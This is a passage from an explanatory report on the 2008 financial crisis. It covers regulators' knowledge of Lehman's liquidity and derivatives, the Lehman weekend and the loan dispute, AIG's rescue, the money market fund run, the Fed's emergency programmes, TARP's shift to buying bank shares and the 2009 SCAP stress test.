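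The monitoring had some effect. Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, testified in 2010 that Lehman had improved its liquidity in response to the tests. A chronology by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) records that Lehman increased its liquidity pool, the stock of cash and easily sold assets it kept for emergencies, from $34 billion to $45 billion. Lehman also issued $4 billion of preferred shares and $5.5 billion of long-term debt. The pool had reached $45 billion by the end of May, but the New York Fed still found it too small in June.

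Timothy Geithner, the New York Fed's president, and Henry Paulson, the Treasury Secretary, repeatedly urged Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, to raise capital or find a partner. But Valukas found no sign that any agency required Lehman to do anything after it failed the tests. The New York Fed's officials pointed out that they were not Lehman's supervisor. The SEC official responsible for Lehman said that by then there had been little room for changes. But in earlier years the SEC had made Lehman remove unsuitable assets from its liquidity pool, so it had some influence over the firm.

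Other warnings also had no effect. In January the SEC had begun inspecting how the investment banks valued their assets. It found that Lehman's price-checking group had too few staff, but never formally presented the findings to the firm. In July the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw Lehman's small banking business, reported that Lehman had broken its own risk limits to make an "outsized bet" on commercial property.

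There was a reasonable argument for caution. Geithner told Valukas that a firm selling assets to reduce its risk could reveal that it had overvalued them, which would frighten its lenders. The argument was stronger in September than in spring, when, as the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission noted, the four firms could still raise new equity.

### Cash that Lehman had already pledged

Monitors also had to find out whether Lehman could use its liquidity pool. Lehman did much of its repo business through a clearing bank, JPMorgan, which held the cash and securities for both sides. Every morning JPMorgan repaid the overnight lenders with its own money, and Lehman paid it back in the afternoon after borrowing again. JPMorgan was therefore exposed to Lehman during the day.

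Over the summer, JPMorgan and other banks that settled Lehman's trades asked it for more collateral. Lehman gave them deposits and securities but continued to count these in its liquidity pool. By June, SEC staff knew that the pool included a $2 billion deposit at Citigroup that Lehman could not withdraw without disrupting its business. They subtracted the deposit from their own figures but let Lehman include it in the figure it published. The SEC's test for an asset was whether a firm could turn it into cash within 24 hours, while Lehman allowed itself five days.

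On August 20, Arthur Angulo of the New York Fed calculated that Lehman had about $7 billion less liquidity than it reported. His colleague Jan Voigts, who monitored the firm on site, compared its internal money transfers to three-card monte, a street card trick. The New York Fed adjusted its own estimate but did not ask Lehman to correct the public figure, and it did not make sure that the SEC knew. On September 12, an SEC analyst wrote that nearly all of Lehman's liquidity pool was tied up, with $15 billion at JPMorgan and $10 billion at other banks.

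Correcting the figure in August might have started the run. But by saying nothing, the agencies left Lehman's creditors relying on a number that neither agency believed. The SEC learned the full extent of the problem only three days before the bankruptcy.

### The missing map of derivatives

Officials knew much less about who would lose money if Lehman failed. *September 2008*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, says that investment banks published the number and total value of their privately negotiated derivatives, but not the terms or the names of the firms on the other side. Nobody could tell from this who would owe how much to whom, or when.

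In August, Patrick Parkinson, a senior economist at the Federal Reserve Board, proposed a plan in case Lehman went bankrupt. Officials would identify which of the firm's activities could seriously harm markets, gather information to judge the effects of a failure, and look for ways to limit the damage. New York Fed officials had just met Lehman to ask about derivatives, and the meeting caused such a stir that they had to promise to ask other firms the same questions. They were very reluctant to request the master agreements, the contracts that would have identified Lehman's counterparties, because doing so would send a "huge negative signal". Paulson agreed that officials needed the data but wanted them to collect it without disrupting markets. In early September, Parkinson circulated a draft letter asking Fuld for the data, but events overtook it within days.

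The New York Fed held a list of Lehman's trading partners with figures for each, but such a list does not show how much each would lose if Lehman failed, after seizing collateral and replacing its contracts. The best time to request that information would have been years earlier, when asking every dealer for it would have looked routine.

### The Lehman weekend

On Tuesday, September 9, Lehman's shares plunged on news that a Korean bank would not invest in it. On Wednesday Lehman announced another large loss, and New York Fed staff drafted a plan for the big Wall Street banks to rescue it. Officials would call the banks together by Friday, with no more than two hours' notice. Paulson would give them until Asian markets opened on Sunday night, New York time, to find the money, and would tell them that the government was willing to let Lehman fail. The New York Fed would decide beforehand how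 much it was prepared to lend, but keep that figure secret.

Baxter told Valukas that the aim was to make bankers think of Long-Term Capital Management, whose rescue private firms had funded, rather than Bear Stearns. When twelve chief executives met at the New York Fed on Friday evening, Paulson told them the government would not contribute a penny. According to Cox, most of them probably took this as a negotiating position and were surprised when it proved true. He thought some people might have prepared differently if they had heard the message more than a week earlier.

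Over the next two days, bankers went through Lehman's books to decide what they could finance. The firm had reported $28 billion of equity, but about $60 billion of its assets, mainly property and private equity, were hard to value. According to Ball, other financial institutions thought these assets were overvalued by $15 billion to $30 billion. At the low estimate Lehman still had $13 billion of equity, and at the high one it was insolvent by $2 billion. Full access to the books therefore did not settle whether Lehman was solvent, and Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, told the commission long afterwards that he still could not say.

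The bankers nevertheless agreed to provide at least $20 billion so that the British bank Barclays could buy Lehman without its worst assets. By Saturday night a deal seemed close. The New York Fed also wanted Barclays to guarantee Lehman's obligations until the sale closed, as JPMorgan had done for Bear Stearns. Without a guarantee, Lehman's trading partners could have kept leaving while the deal was pending.

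Under British rules, Barclays's shareholders had to approve such a guarantee, and organising a vote would take a month or two. Accounts differ on when American officials found out. The British regulator, the Financial Services Authority, reported that its chairman warned Geithner on Saturday evening that a proposal would raise significant issues. According to the commission, Barclays's leaders told Paulson, Geithner and Cox on Sunday morning that the regulator had declined to approve the deal. Baxter recalled that the New York Fed learned of the problem only late on Sunday. In each account, officials discovered a basic legal condition of the sale after they had built the rescue around it.

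A waiver might not have been enough. Alistair Darling, Britain's finance minister, said two years later that he had vetoed the deal because he did not want British taxpayers to back an American bank. Bank of America, the other possible buyer, had already turned to Merrill Lynch.

That Sunday the Federal Reserve widened the range of collateral it accepted from investment banks, but Lehman's New York brokerage could pledge only assets it had held on Friday. Baxter told Lehman's representatives that the company should file for bankruptcy. Lehman's parent company filed at 1:45 on Monday morning, September 15. The Fed then kept the New York brokerage open for a few days, lending it $28 billion on the first night, until Barclays bought most of it.

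The London brokerage had no such support. It depended entirely on the parent, which gathered the group's cash in New York and sent it out again. The New York Fed had not known about this dependence, and Voigts told Valukas that the extent of it surprised him. After six months inside the firm, the New York Fed had daily figures for Lehman's cash but did not properly understand how the money moved between Lehman's companies.

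### The dispute over a Federal Reserve loan

In 2008 the Federal Reserve could lend to firms other than banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if the loan was "secured to the satisfaction" of the reserve bank making it. Bernanke and his colleagues say this requirement left them unable to save Lehman, which did not have enough collateral for the loan it needed. In their view, a loan would have paid off the first creditors to leave, Lehman would still have failed, and taxpayers would have lost tens of billions of dollars. They add that Bear Stearns had a buyer and AIG had valuable insurance companies to pledge.

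Ball argues that Lehman had plenty of collateral and points out that the law did not require a borrower to be solvent. The New York Fed's own tests suggest why a loan could have worked. When repo lenders stop lending, the borrower gets back the bonds it pledged. The hypothetical firm above loses $70 billion of repo and regains at least $70 billion of bonds. At a haircut of 16.7 percent, it could borrow about $58 billion from the Fed against those bonds, more than its $40 billion shortage. The tests did not count this money because they excluded loans from the Fed.

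For Lehman itself, Ball estimates the cash it needed to stay open for some weeks or months:

- It needed about $88 billion, including $66 billion to replace repo falling due by October 13.
- It had at least $131 billion of securities that the PDCF accepted under its widened rules.
- With a haircut of 16.7 percent, which the Fed actually charged Lehman's brokerage after the bankruptcy, those securities would have supported a loan of $109 billion.

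He also considers an extreme case in which Lehman must repay everything except its $115 billion of long-term debt. Lehman would have needed $455 billion and could have pledged about $570 billion of assets. This case is less persuasive because the Fed would have had to accept every asset Lehman owned, including the property the bankers distrusted.

The estimate of $88 billion is more realistic, though it depends on how customers would have behaved. Paulson feared that an emergency loan would drive Lehman's clients away. If Lehman lost repo funding, it would get back bonds that it could pledge for a new loan, but it would get none back when a client withdrew cash or a trading partner demanded collateral. Ball's figures leave a margin of only about $21 billion for such losses. Parkinson had seen the same problem. On July 13 he was confident that Fed loans could replace Lehman's repo, but a week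 later he told Bernanke and others that lending would not guarantee Lehman's survival and would be a gamble, though perhaps one worth taking.

Ball's account of how officials made the decision is better supported. He found no evidence that anyone compared Lehman's collateral with its needs before the bankruptcy, or that legal limits held officials back. The staff plan of September 10 listed several legal questions, but not whether the Fed could lend. In July, William Dudley, who ran the New York Fed's markets group, had proposed moving $60 billion of Lehman's illiquid assets into a vehicle like Maiden Lane, with $55 billion of Fed financing. The economics blog The Baseline Scenario said this plan was hard to reconcile with the claim that a rescue was impossible, but acknowledged that the Fed might have judged the assets too poor.

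Bernanke's explanation also changed. On September 23 he told Congress that the Fed and the Treasury had declined to commit public money, and that investors had had time to protect themselves. He did not cite a lack of collateral until October 7. He later said he regretted not being more straightforward in September. When the commission asked how large the shortage was, he gave no figure.

The Fed could probably have made a well-secured loan that kept Lehman open for several weeks, perhaps long enough for Barclays's shareholders to vote. Lehman's survival after that is much less certain, given the doubts about its solvency. Bernanke told Valukas that he could have saved the firm if he had been able to inject capital, a power Congress gave the Treasury in October. The commission attributed the decision not to rescue Lehman to several causes, including the lack of a buyer, fear of political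 criticism and a mistaken belief that markets were ready for the failure.

### Would better data have saved Lehman?

By June the authorities had identified Lehman as the weakest of the four investment banks, measured its shortage of cash and advised the firm on how to reduce it. By late August they also knew that its published liquidity figure was too high. More precise figures would have led them to the same diagnosis. But they did not decide to use their influence while Lehman could still raise money, and later they lacked the power to supply capital themselves.

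The important gaps in officials' knowledge were about what a failure would do and how a sale would work. They did not know what Lehman's derivatives counterparties would lose, how its London unit got its cash or what British law required of Barclays. They also lacked a reliable value for Lehman's property, but the bankers' estimates suggest that the difficulty was more one of judgement than of missing records.

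Better data might still have changed the decision to let Lehman fail, if officials had underestimated the damage. Bernanke denies that he did. He told Valukas that he had expected the harm to be between 90 and 95 on a scale from 0 to 100, and that it turned out to be "maybe 140". Ball doubts that Bernanke expected so much harm, because he and others sounded much calmer just before the bankruptcy and at a Federal Reserve meeting the day after it. If Ball is right, a map of who depended on Lehman could have strengthened the case for a loan, but it would not have removed the political opposition to bailouts, which Ball thinks strongly influenced Paulson.

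A better argument is that earlier information would have made the failure less destructive. Valukas told a congressional committee that regulators could have "softened" the collapse by acting sooner, according to Courthouse News' *Collapse of Lehman Bros. Examined*. For example, if American and British officials had known how Lehman's London unit got its money, they could have discussed emergency funding for it before the weekend. They could also have looked for the money market funds that held Lehman's commercial paper. Investors began pulling out of funds with known exposure to Lehman soon after it failed, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

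## AIG and the bank rescue: what had been prepared and what had not

On Friday, September 12, 2008, while Paulson and Geithner were telling bankers to find a buyer for Lehman, executives of the insurer AIG were in the same building asking how to get an emergency loan. AIG had about $1 trillion of assets, but most of its cash belonged to its insurance subsidiaries, and state regulators limited how much of that cash the parent company could take.

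### Two drains on AIG's cash

Securities lending was one drain on AIG's cash. AIG's life insurers lent bonds to other firms and received cash, which they had to repay when the borrowers returned the bonds. AIG kept only about 20 percent of the cash and put much of the rest into mortgage bonds. If many borrowers returned the bonds at once, AIG would have to sell the mortgage bonds in a falling market.

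The other drain was credit default swaps. The buyer of a credit default swap pays a regular fee, and the seller promises to cover the loss if a particular debt defaults. A unit called AIG Financial Products had sold swaps, many of them to large banks, on CDOs (securities made from pooled debts). The contracts also required AIG to hand over collateral if the CDOs lost value or if AIG's own credit rating fell.

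Suppose a bank owns a CDO worth $100 million and buys a swap on it from AIG. While AIG's rating is high, it has to post collateral only for a fall in price beyond the first $10 million. The CDO drops to $80 million, so AIG posts $10 million. If a rating agency then downgrades AIG, the allowance disappears and AIG owes another $10 million at once, even if the CDO has not missed a payment. A downgrade therefore increases AIG's need for cash just as it makes lenders less willing to provide any.

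### What officials knew about AIG

State insurance regulators found losses in AIG's securities lending business in 2007. That November they privately told the Office of Thrift Supervision, which supervised the whole group because AIG owned a savings bank, that the losses had reached about $1 billion. The Office was worried about how AIG valued the CDOs behind its swaps, but did not tell the state regulators. According to GAO's 2011 review of the rescue, neither the Office nor the state regulators told the Federal Reserve about AIG's problems before the summer of 2008.

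AIG disclosed in its annual reports the total value of the swaps it had written. But John Reich, who had run the Office of Thrift Supervision, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that as late as September 2008 he had "no clue" what AIG's liability on the swaps was. His examiners had briefly reviewed the swaps a week before Goldman Sachs first demanded collateral. They judged the risk too small to measure and put off a closer look.

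The New York Fed did not supervise AIG, but its staff followed the firm through public information and understood the danger quite well. A February 2008 memo noted the losses on swaps. On August 11 the staff first met with the Office of Thrift Supervision about AIG. The Office was "generally comfortable" with the firm's access to cash, but the staff disagreed. Three days later New York Fed analyst Kevin Coffey listed six weaknesses, including the demands for collateral that a downgrade would trigger. On September 2 his colleague Danielle Vicente called AIG's cash position "precarious".

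AIG's chief executive, Robert Willumstad, had also sought help, asking Geithner on July 29 whether AIG could borrow from the Federal Reserve. By Willumstad's account, Geithner replied that letting AIG borrow would probably cause the run the company feared. Willumstad asked again on September 9. Geithner did not recall him presenting any evidence of an immediate crisis, and has said that the New York Fed first received non-public information about AIG on September 12. Officials told GAO that the four big investment banks had taken up much of their attention since March.

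The New York Fed had AIG's internal figures for four days before the rescue, compared with six months for Lehman's. Its analysis of public sources was good enough to justify asking for AIG's figures in August.

### The $85 billion loan

Estimates of how much cash AIG needed changed daily.

| Date in September 2008 | Estimated need |
|---|---|
| 11–12 | $20–40 billion |
| 13 | $30–40 billion |
| 14 | $35–124 billion |

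The top figure was a worst case. Potential investors complained that AIG did not understand its own needs, and a New York Fed official said the parent company did not know what its subsidiaries needed. The weekend's talks produced at least $30 billion in possible private funding, which would have covered the lower part of Friday's range but fell far short of the worst case. AIG's board rejected one group's $30 billion proposal, which relied on a $20 billion credit line from the Federal Reserve.

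On Monday, September 15, rating agencies downgraded AIG, which increased its cash needs by about $20 billion. The New York Fed asked JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs to organise a loan from a group of banks, but Lehman had filed for bankruptcy that morning and the banks decided to keep their cash. Kohn (2009), by then the Federal Reserve's vice chairman, told the Senate that Lehman's collapse had made firms much less willing to take risks.

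On Tuesday the Federal Reserve authorised a loan to AIG of up to $85 billion. The New York Fed's *Statement by the FRBNY Regarding AIG Transaction* (2008) describes a two-year secured loan that came with a 79.9 percent stake in the company and was meant to give it "breathing room".

GAO found only one quantitative analysis of whether AIG's failure would endanger the financial system. It used past returns on AIG's shares and concluded that the firm was not systemically important. Officials explained that they had done the analysis before Lehman's bankruptcy. A more basic weakness is that past share returns cannot show which banks relied on AIG's swaps.

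The written arguments were better. On Sunday, Alejandro LaTorre of the New York Fed set out the pros and cons of a loan. He pointed out that European banks had bought swaps from AIG to reduce the capital they had to hold, so they would need more capital if AIG failed. He also noted that a loan might be too small, would reward poor risk management and would look "incoherent" if Lehman got nothing. His colleague Adam Ashcraft thought AIG was threatening a fire sale to scare officials into lending. The memos identified how losses could spread, but officials had no estimate of their size at each bank.

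The loan was too small, as LaTorre had feared. Federal commitments to AIG eventually reached $182.3 billion. In November the Treasury bought $40 billion of AIG's preferred shares, and the New York Fed set up a company, Maiden Lane III, to buy the CDOs from AIG's trading partners. In return, the partners cancelled their swaps with AIG, which ended the collateral calls on those swaps.

The Congressional Oversight Panel, which monitored the bank rescue fund, concluded that the government could have pressed private firms to share the cost (Luhby, 2010, *AIG bailout spared Wall Street, watchdog says*). The panel rejected officials' claim that they had to choose between a full rescue and letting AIG fail. The Treasury replied that there had been only hours to decide. That is a fair defence of the decision on September 16, when the banks had just refused to lend, but a weaker one for the seven weeks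 after Willumstad first asked for help. GAO's lessons were to look for private money sooner and compile the necessary information in advance. It also suggested that regulators watch for collateral disputes, because trading partners had been challenging AIG's valuations since 2007.

### How a Lehman loss became a run on money market funds

On the day of the AIG loan, officials were also facing a run on money market funds. These funds kept their shares at a constant price of $1, so investors treated them much like bank accounts. One of them, the Reserve Primary Fund, owned $785 million of Lehman's debt, according to SuperSummary's guide to *Too Big To Fail*, Andrew Ross Sorkin's book about the crisis. After Lehman went bankrupt, the fund's shares were worth less than $1.

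A small loss can start a run on such a fund. Suppose a fund has 100 shares priced at $1 each and loses $1. If it redeems the first 50 shares at full price, it has $49 left for the other 50, or 98 cents a share, so investors do better by leaving early. Investors in other funds could not be sure what those funds held, so they had reason to leave too.

*The Financial Crisis* (Swagel 2009) describes what followed as seen from the Treasury, where Swagel was assistant secretary for economic policy. Investors withdrew about $200 billion from money market funds between September 5 and 19. To meet withdrawals, the funds hoarded cash and stopped buying commercial paper, which many companies sell to pay their bills. Overnight rates on asset-backed commercial paper rose from 2.4 percent on September 12 to 5.7 percent five days later. Companies called the Treasury to say they were worried about making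 payroll.

Officials had a rough idea of the funds' exposure. That week Federal Reserve staff told the rate-setting committee that money market funds had lent even more widely to AIG than to Lehman. But a total for all funds does not show which one holds enough of a failed firm's debt for its shares to fall below $1. Funds had to report their full holdings only quarterly, and could file weeks after the quarter ended. Swagel thought the Treasury could hardly have foreseen the Reserve fund's losses, and it could not have done so from the reports it routinely received. But the SEC, which regulated the funds, could have asked the largest ones about Lehman during the summer.

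On the night of September 17, staff at the Treasury and the Federal Reserve discussed their options by telephone. By Friday morning the Treasury was offering to guarantee investors' holdings in the funds, and the Federal Reserve had announced a programme to help the funds raise cash without a fire sale. Banks complained that savers would now move money from bank deposits into the guaranteed funds. Swagel recalled that nearly every Treasury action had some side effect that officials had not fully foreseen.

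### The Federal Reserve's new lending programmes

The government's standing emergency tools were mainly for banks. *The 2007-2009 Financial Crisis* (Liang and Metrick, 2018) lists deposit insurance, the power to close failing banks or guarantee their debts, and the Federal Reserve's discount window, which lent to non-banks only in extreme circumstances. Much of the panic was outside the banks, so the Federal Reserve used its emergency powers to create new programmes during 2008.

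| Programme | What it did | Announced | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term Securities Lending Facility | Lent Treasury bonds to securities dealers against bonds that were harder to sell | March 11 | March 27 |
| Primary Dealer Credit Facility | Lent cash overnight to securities dealers | March 16 | March 17 |
| Money market fund liquidity facility | Lent to banks that bought asset-backed commercial paper from the funds | September 19 | September 22 |
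| Commercial Paper Funding Facility | Financed purchases of three-month paper directly from issuers | October 7 | October 27 |
| Money Market Investor Funding Facility | Offered to finance purchases of other short-term debt from the funds | October 21 | November 24 |
| Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility (TALF) | Lent to investors buying securities backed by consumer and business loans | November 25 | March 25, 2009 |

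These dates show how long each programme took to open after officials announced it, not the full time spent designing it. The wait ranged from one day for the dealers' cash facility to four months for the TALF, which made its first loans on March 25, according to Sheppard Mullin's *What's New with the Financial Stability Plan* (2009). Overnight loans to dealers could go through firms and settlement banks that the New York Fed already dealt with, while the TALF had to reach new borrowers and set terms for several kinds of security.

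The Federal Reserve could lend against good collateral, with a sufficient haircut, even when it was unsure which firms were solvent. But its loans could not replace capital that banks had lost on mortgages. The Treasury had been thinking about that problem since the spring.

### The "Break the Glass" memo

When Paulson arrived at the Treasury in 2006, he told staff to prepare for a financial shock. They considered events such as terrorist attacks, the failure of a large firm and heavy losses at hedge funds, and drew up broad responses. After Bear Stearns collapsed, Swagel and his colleague Neel Kashkari wrote a memo on what to do if the whole banking system ran short of capital. It went through more than a dozen drafts in March and April 2008, with comments from the Federal Reserve. In *Bank Capital, Phase 1 Recapitalizing the Banking System* (2018), Jester, Nason and Norton, who also worked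 on the rescue at the Treasury, date Paulson's request for such options to February, before Bear Stearns failed.

The memo compared four options:

| Option | How it would help | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Buy banks' mortgage assets | Removes doubtful assets and gives them a market price | Adds little capital unless the government pays more than the banks' own valuation |
| Insure those assets | Limits banks' future losses | Hides the cost to taxpayers until the losses arrive |
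| Buy shares in banks | Adds capital directly | Makes the government a part-owner of banks |
| Refinance risky mortgages with a federal guarantee | Reduces defaults, so the assets recover | Helps borrowers whom many in Congress thought irresponsible |

Swagel and Kashkari proposed a fund of $500 billion. They started from an outside estimate that American financial firms would lose $250 billion on mortgage securities, and expected a mix of asset purchases, share purchases and private investment to roughly offset those losses. Paulson preferred buying assets because he disliked anything resembling nationalisation.

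In April, Paulson took Kashkari and Swagel to show Bernanke their plan. It was about ten pages long, and Kashkari later described it as "No details, just concepts" (McCormick 2023, *Break the Glass*). The Treasury did not ask Congress for the money. The economy was still growing, and officials feared that a failed request could itself start a panic. Swagel expected Congress to act only when Paulson and Bernanke could say that collapse was near, by which time it might be too late.

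The Treasury's forecasts also understated how bad things could get. In February its staff predicted unemployment of 5.5 to 6 percent by the end of the year, or at least 6.5 percent if financial markets did worse than expected. Unemployment reached 7.2 percent. Swagel blamed linear models, which assume that doubling the financial trouble doubles the economic damage. The staff had warned of this limitation in their memos.

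### The $700 billion law

When Paulson decided on September 17 to seek a large rescue fund, his staff returned to the options in the spring memo. He chose to buy assets, and on September 20 the Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion. Because they had the memo, officials did not have to invent the options that week, but it did not cover how to value or buy the assets. It also included no plan for the run on money market funds, which was the most urgent problem at the time.

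The House of Representatives rejected the bill on September 29, and share prices fell almost 9 percent that day. An amended version became law on October 3 and created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). The law defined troubled assets as mortgages and related securities, and any other financial instrument that the Treasury Secretary, after consulting the Federal Reserve's chairman, judged it necessary to buy for financial stability. Jester and colleagues had wanted broad authority because they doubted that asset purchases would be enough. The second part of the definition let the Treasury buy shares in banks.

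Some economists had argued for share purchases from the beginning. Swagel replied that House Republicans would not have voted for what looked like nationalising banks, and that Democrats would not have passed such an unpopular bill without Republican votes. He also insisted that Paulson had meant to buy assets. Jester and colleagues agree that Paulson preferred this, but recall that Bernanke and Treasury staff told him before the law passed that share purchases would probably be needed. They also recall that Paulson told President Bush the same. Both accounts come from people defending their own work, as Swagel admits of his. Together they suggest that the Treasury was already moving away from its public plan while Congress was still debating it.

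### Why the Treasury bought shares instead

One argument for buying a bank's shares instead of its loans is that the same money adds more capital. Take a bank with $100 of assets and $4 of capital. If the government buys $10 of its loans at the value in the bank's accounts, the bank has cash instead of loans, but its capital is still $4. If the government pays $11 for the same loans, capital rises to $5. If it spends $10 on new shares instead, capital rises to $14.

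Swagel argued that asset purchases could add capital without overpaying, because announcing them would raise market prices. This works for assets a bank has already written down to panic prices, but a bank that still values a loan above the new market price would have to record a loss when it sold the loan. Jester and colleagues worried about this case because an auction could reveal larger losses than investors had expected.

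The Treasury also lacked the information to buy assets quickly. There were more than 20,000 mortgage securities, each backed by its own pool of loans with different ages, borrowers and default rates. Staff and outside economists designed reverse auctions, in which sellers compete by offering lower prices, and had them nearly ready by late October. But the first, in December, would have bought only a few hundred million dollars of securities, when banks had an estimated $2 trillion of distressed assets. Even if later auctions had bought the $5 billion or $10 billion a month that Swagel thought likely, spending the fund could have taken two years or more.

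Markets were moving much faster. The Dow Jones share index fell 18 percent in the week after the law passed, and the interest rate banks charged each other for one-month loans rose sharply. Treasury staff and bank regulators finished the terms for buying bank shares in four days, from October 9 to 13. They could use one standard contract for every bank, and the only figure they needed was risk-weighted assets, which each bank already reported to regulators. Each bank could sell the Treasury preferred shares worth 1 to 3 percent of that figure, up to $25 billion.

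The Treasury could not force a healthy bank to accept the money, so it made the terms attractive. The shares it bought paid a dividend of 5 percent for five years and 9 percent after that, and carried almost no voting rights. Offering the money to strong and weak banks alike also avoided identifying the weak ones. On October 13 the heads of the nine largest banks agreed to take part. At the same time, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) promised to guarantee new bank debt.

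The premium that banks charged each other for one-month loans, over the expected overnight rate, fell from almost 3.5 percentage points to about 1. The capital and the guarantee arrived together, so the fall alone doesn't show which mattered more. Swagel cites research by Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales that found the guarantees accounted for most of the benefit to investors.

Officials had planned enough to choose buying shares in banks over buying their assets, but they lacked the data to work out how much capital each bank needed. They based the programme's $250 billion total on the money available. Congress had released only the first half of the $700 billion, and the Treasury wanted to keep some of that in reserve. Nobody based the investment in each bank on an estimate of its losses in a severe recession.

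By early November the New York Fed had estimated that banks would be short of perhaps another $100 billion in capital in a moderate recession, and a further $250 billion or more in a severe one. With banks still needing so much capital, Paulson announced on November 12 that the Treasury would not buy mortgage assets after all. The estimates covered the banking system as a whole, but investors wanted to know which banks were short. Citigroup and Bank of America had been among the nine banks given capital in October, and investors' doubts about them soon led the government to give each more capital and agree to cover some of its losses.

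## The 2009 stress test of nineteen banks

On February 10, 2009, the Treasury under its new Secretary, Timothy Geithner, announced that regulators would test whether the largest American banks had enough capital to withstand a deeper recession. The tests began on February 25, and ten weeks later officials published the results for each bank.

The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP) covered the nineteen American bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with more than $100 billion of assets. Together they held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. They included Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had become bank holding companies the week after Lehman failed. The Federal Reserve led the test, working with the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. More than 150 examiners, economists and analysts took part.

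### How the supervisors built the test

The Federal Reserve's paper *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (April 24, 2009) describes the method. The supervisors first wrote two scenarios for 2009 and 2010. The baseline was an average of private forecasts. In the "more adverse" scenario, the economy shrank by 3.3 percent in 2009, unemployment averaged 10.3 percent in 2010, and house prices fell 22 percent in the first year and 7 percent in the second. Based on past forecast errors, the Federal Reserve put the chance of unemployment that high at about 10 percent. Many observers thought the scenario too mild. It also became less extreme during the test, because forecasters raised their prediction for 2010 unemployment from 8.8 to 9.3 percent.

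In early March every bank filled in the same template with its expected losses on twelve types of loan and on securities, and its expected earnings, all starting from the balance sheet of December 31, 2008. The supervisors also asked for details of the loans. For mortgages these included the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, and the year the bank made the loan. Five firms with large trading businesses also had to estimate their losses if the market moves of the second half of 2008 happened again, all at once.

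The supervisors gave the banks a range of two-year loss rates for each type of loan as a guide. In the adverse scenario, the range was 3 to 4 percent for the safest mortgages, 21 to 28 percent for subprime mortgages and 18 to 20 percent for credit cards. A bank that wanted to use a lower rate had to produce strong evidence. If the supervisors' estimate of a bank's earnings was lower than the bank's own, they used the lower figure.

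Most teams compared one kind of asset across all nineteen banks, so they could spot a bank that expected smaller losses than its rivals on similar loans. The securities team examined more than 100,000 securities.

GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a review of the test, describes how the agencies settled their disagreements. In April 2009, accounting rule-makers allowed banks to report smaller losses on some securities that had fallen in price. Some staff wanted to apply the new rule throughout the test. After much discussion, the agencies applied it in the baseline scenario but not in the adverse one, where banks might have to sell those securities at distressed prices. The Federal Reserve had set up a voting system for such disputes, but the agencies generally reached consensus without it.

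Like OFHEO's test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the SCAP covered only the assets that firms already had. This limitation probably did less harm in 2009, because the banks had tightened their lending standards.

### The capital calculation

The supervisors combined their estimates for each bank in one sum:

capital at the end = capital at the start + earnings − losses − additions to reserves

Earnings here are income after running costs but before losses. Reserves are amounts a bank has already deducted from its profits to cover loans it expects to go bad. Each bank had to finish 2010 with enough reserves for the losses it could expect in 2011, so most would have had to add to their reserves.

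A hypothetical bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, and supervisors require it to finish the stress test with capital of at least 4 percent of those assets.

| | Amount | Share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| Capital at the start | $60 billion | 6% |
| Plus earnings | $35 billion | |
| Minus losses | $60 billion | |
| Minus additions to reserves | $5 billion | |
| Capital at the end | $30 billion | 3% |
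| Capital required | $40 billion | 4% |
| Capital the bank must raise | $10 billion | 1% |

The amount of capital the bank must raise is a small difference between large estimates, so it is sensitive to errors in them. If losses were 10% higher, at $66 billion instead of $60 billion, the bank would have to raise $16 billion instead of $10 billion, an increase of 60%.

The real calculation also allowed for taxes and for dividends on preferred shares, and it had two floors. The 4 percent floor applied to common equity, the part of a bank's capital that belongs to its ordinary shareholders and takes losses first. A 6 percent floor applied to Tier 1 capital, a wider measure that also includes preferred shares. The preferred shares the Treasury had bought in October 2008 therefore counted towards the Tier 1 floor but not the common equity floor. At the end of 2008, Citigroup had Tier 1 capital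 of almost 12 percent of its risk-weighted assets, but common equity of only 2.3 percent.

### Ten banks short of capital

The Federal Reserve published the results on May 7 in a second paper with the same main title, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). In the adverse scenario, the nineteen banks would lose $599 billion over two years. They would lose 9.1 percent of their loans, more than American commercial banks had lost in any two years since 1921, including during the Great Depression.

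Nine banks had enough capital. The other ten would have needed another $185 billion at the end of 2008, nearly all of it common equity. The supervisors reduced this to $75 billion to account for the steps the banks had since taken to add capital and for their results in the first quarter of 2009. Each of the ten had until June 8 to submit a plan for raising the capital and until November 9 to carry it out.

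| Bank | Shortage at the end of 2008 | Shortage published in May 2009 | Raised by November 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | $46.5 billion | $33.9 billion | $35.9 billion |
| Wells Fargo | $17.3 billion | $13.7 billion | $13.7 billion |
| GMAC | $6.7 billion | $11.5 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Citigroup | $92.6 billion | $5.5 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Six others together | $22.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $16.8 billion |

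Citigroup accounts for $87 billion of the $110 billion drop between the first two columns, largely because it was offering to exchange its preferred shares for common shares. The exchange brought in no new money, but it left Citigroup better able to absorb losses because a bank does not owe its common shareholders a fixed dividend.

Much of the improvement in the following months was of this kind. GAO found that the nineteen banks' common equity rose by 51 percent during 2009, to $622 billion, while their total Tier 1 capital rose by only 1 percent. But the Tier 1 figure understates what they raised from private investors, since several used new money to buy back preferred shares from the Treasury.

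The deadline made banks raise capital quickly. Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley together issued more than $16 billion of shares and debt the day after the results. Only GMAC, a car-loan company, could not raise enough private money. Regulators reduced the amount it still needed from $5.6 billion to $3.8 billion, mainly because it had lost less than they had feared from the bankruptcies of General Motors and Chrysler. The Treasury supplied the money on December 30. Lehman had faced no deadline to raise capital after failing its tests in 2008.

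### The scenario and what happened

Unemployment rose about as high as in the adverse scenario, reaching 10 percent at the end of 2009. House prices fell about 2 percent that year, far less than the drop of more than 20 percent in the scenario. GAO compared the banks' 2009 losses with half of the two-year loss rates that the supervisors had suggested.

| Type of loan | Half of the two-year rate in the scenario | Actual loss rate in 2009 |
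|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 3.5–4.25% | 1.9% |
| Second mortgages | 6–8% | 4.4% |
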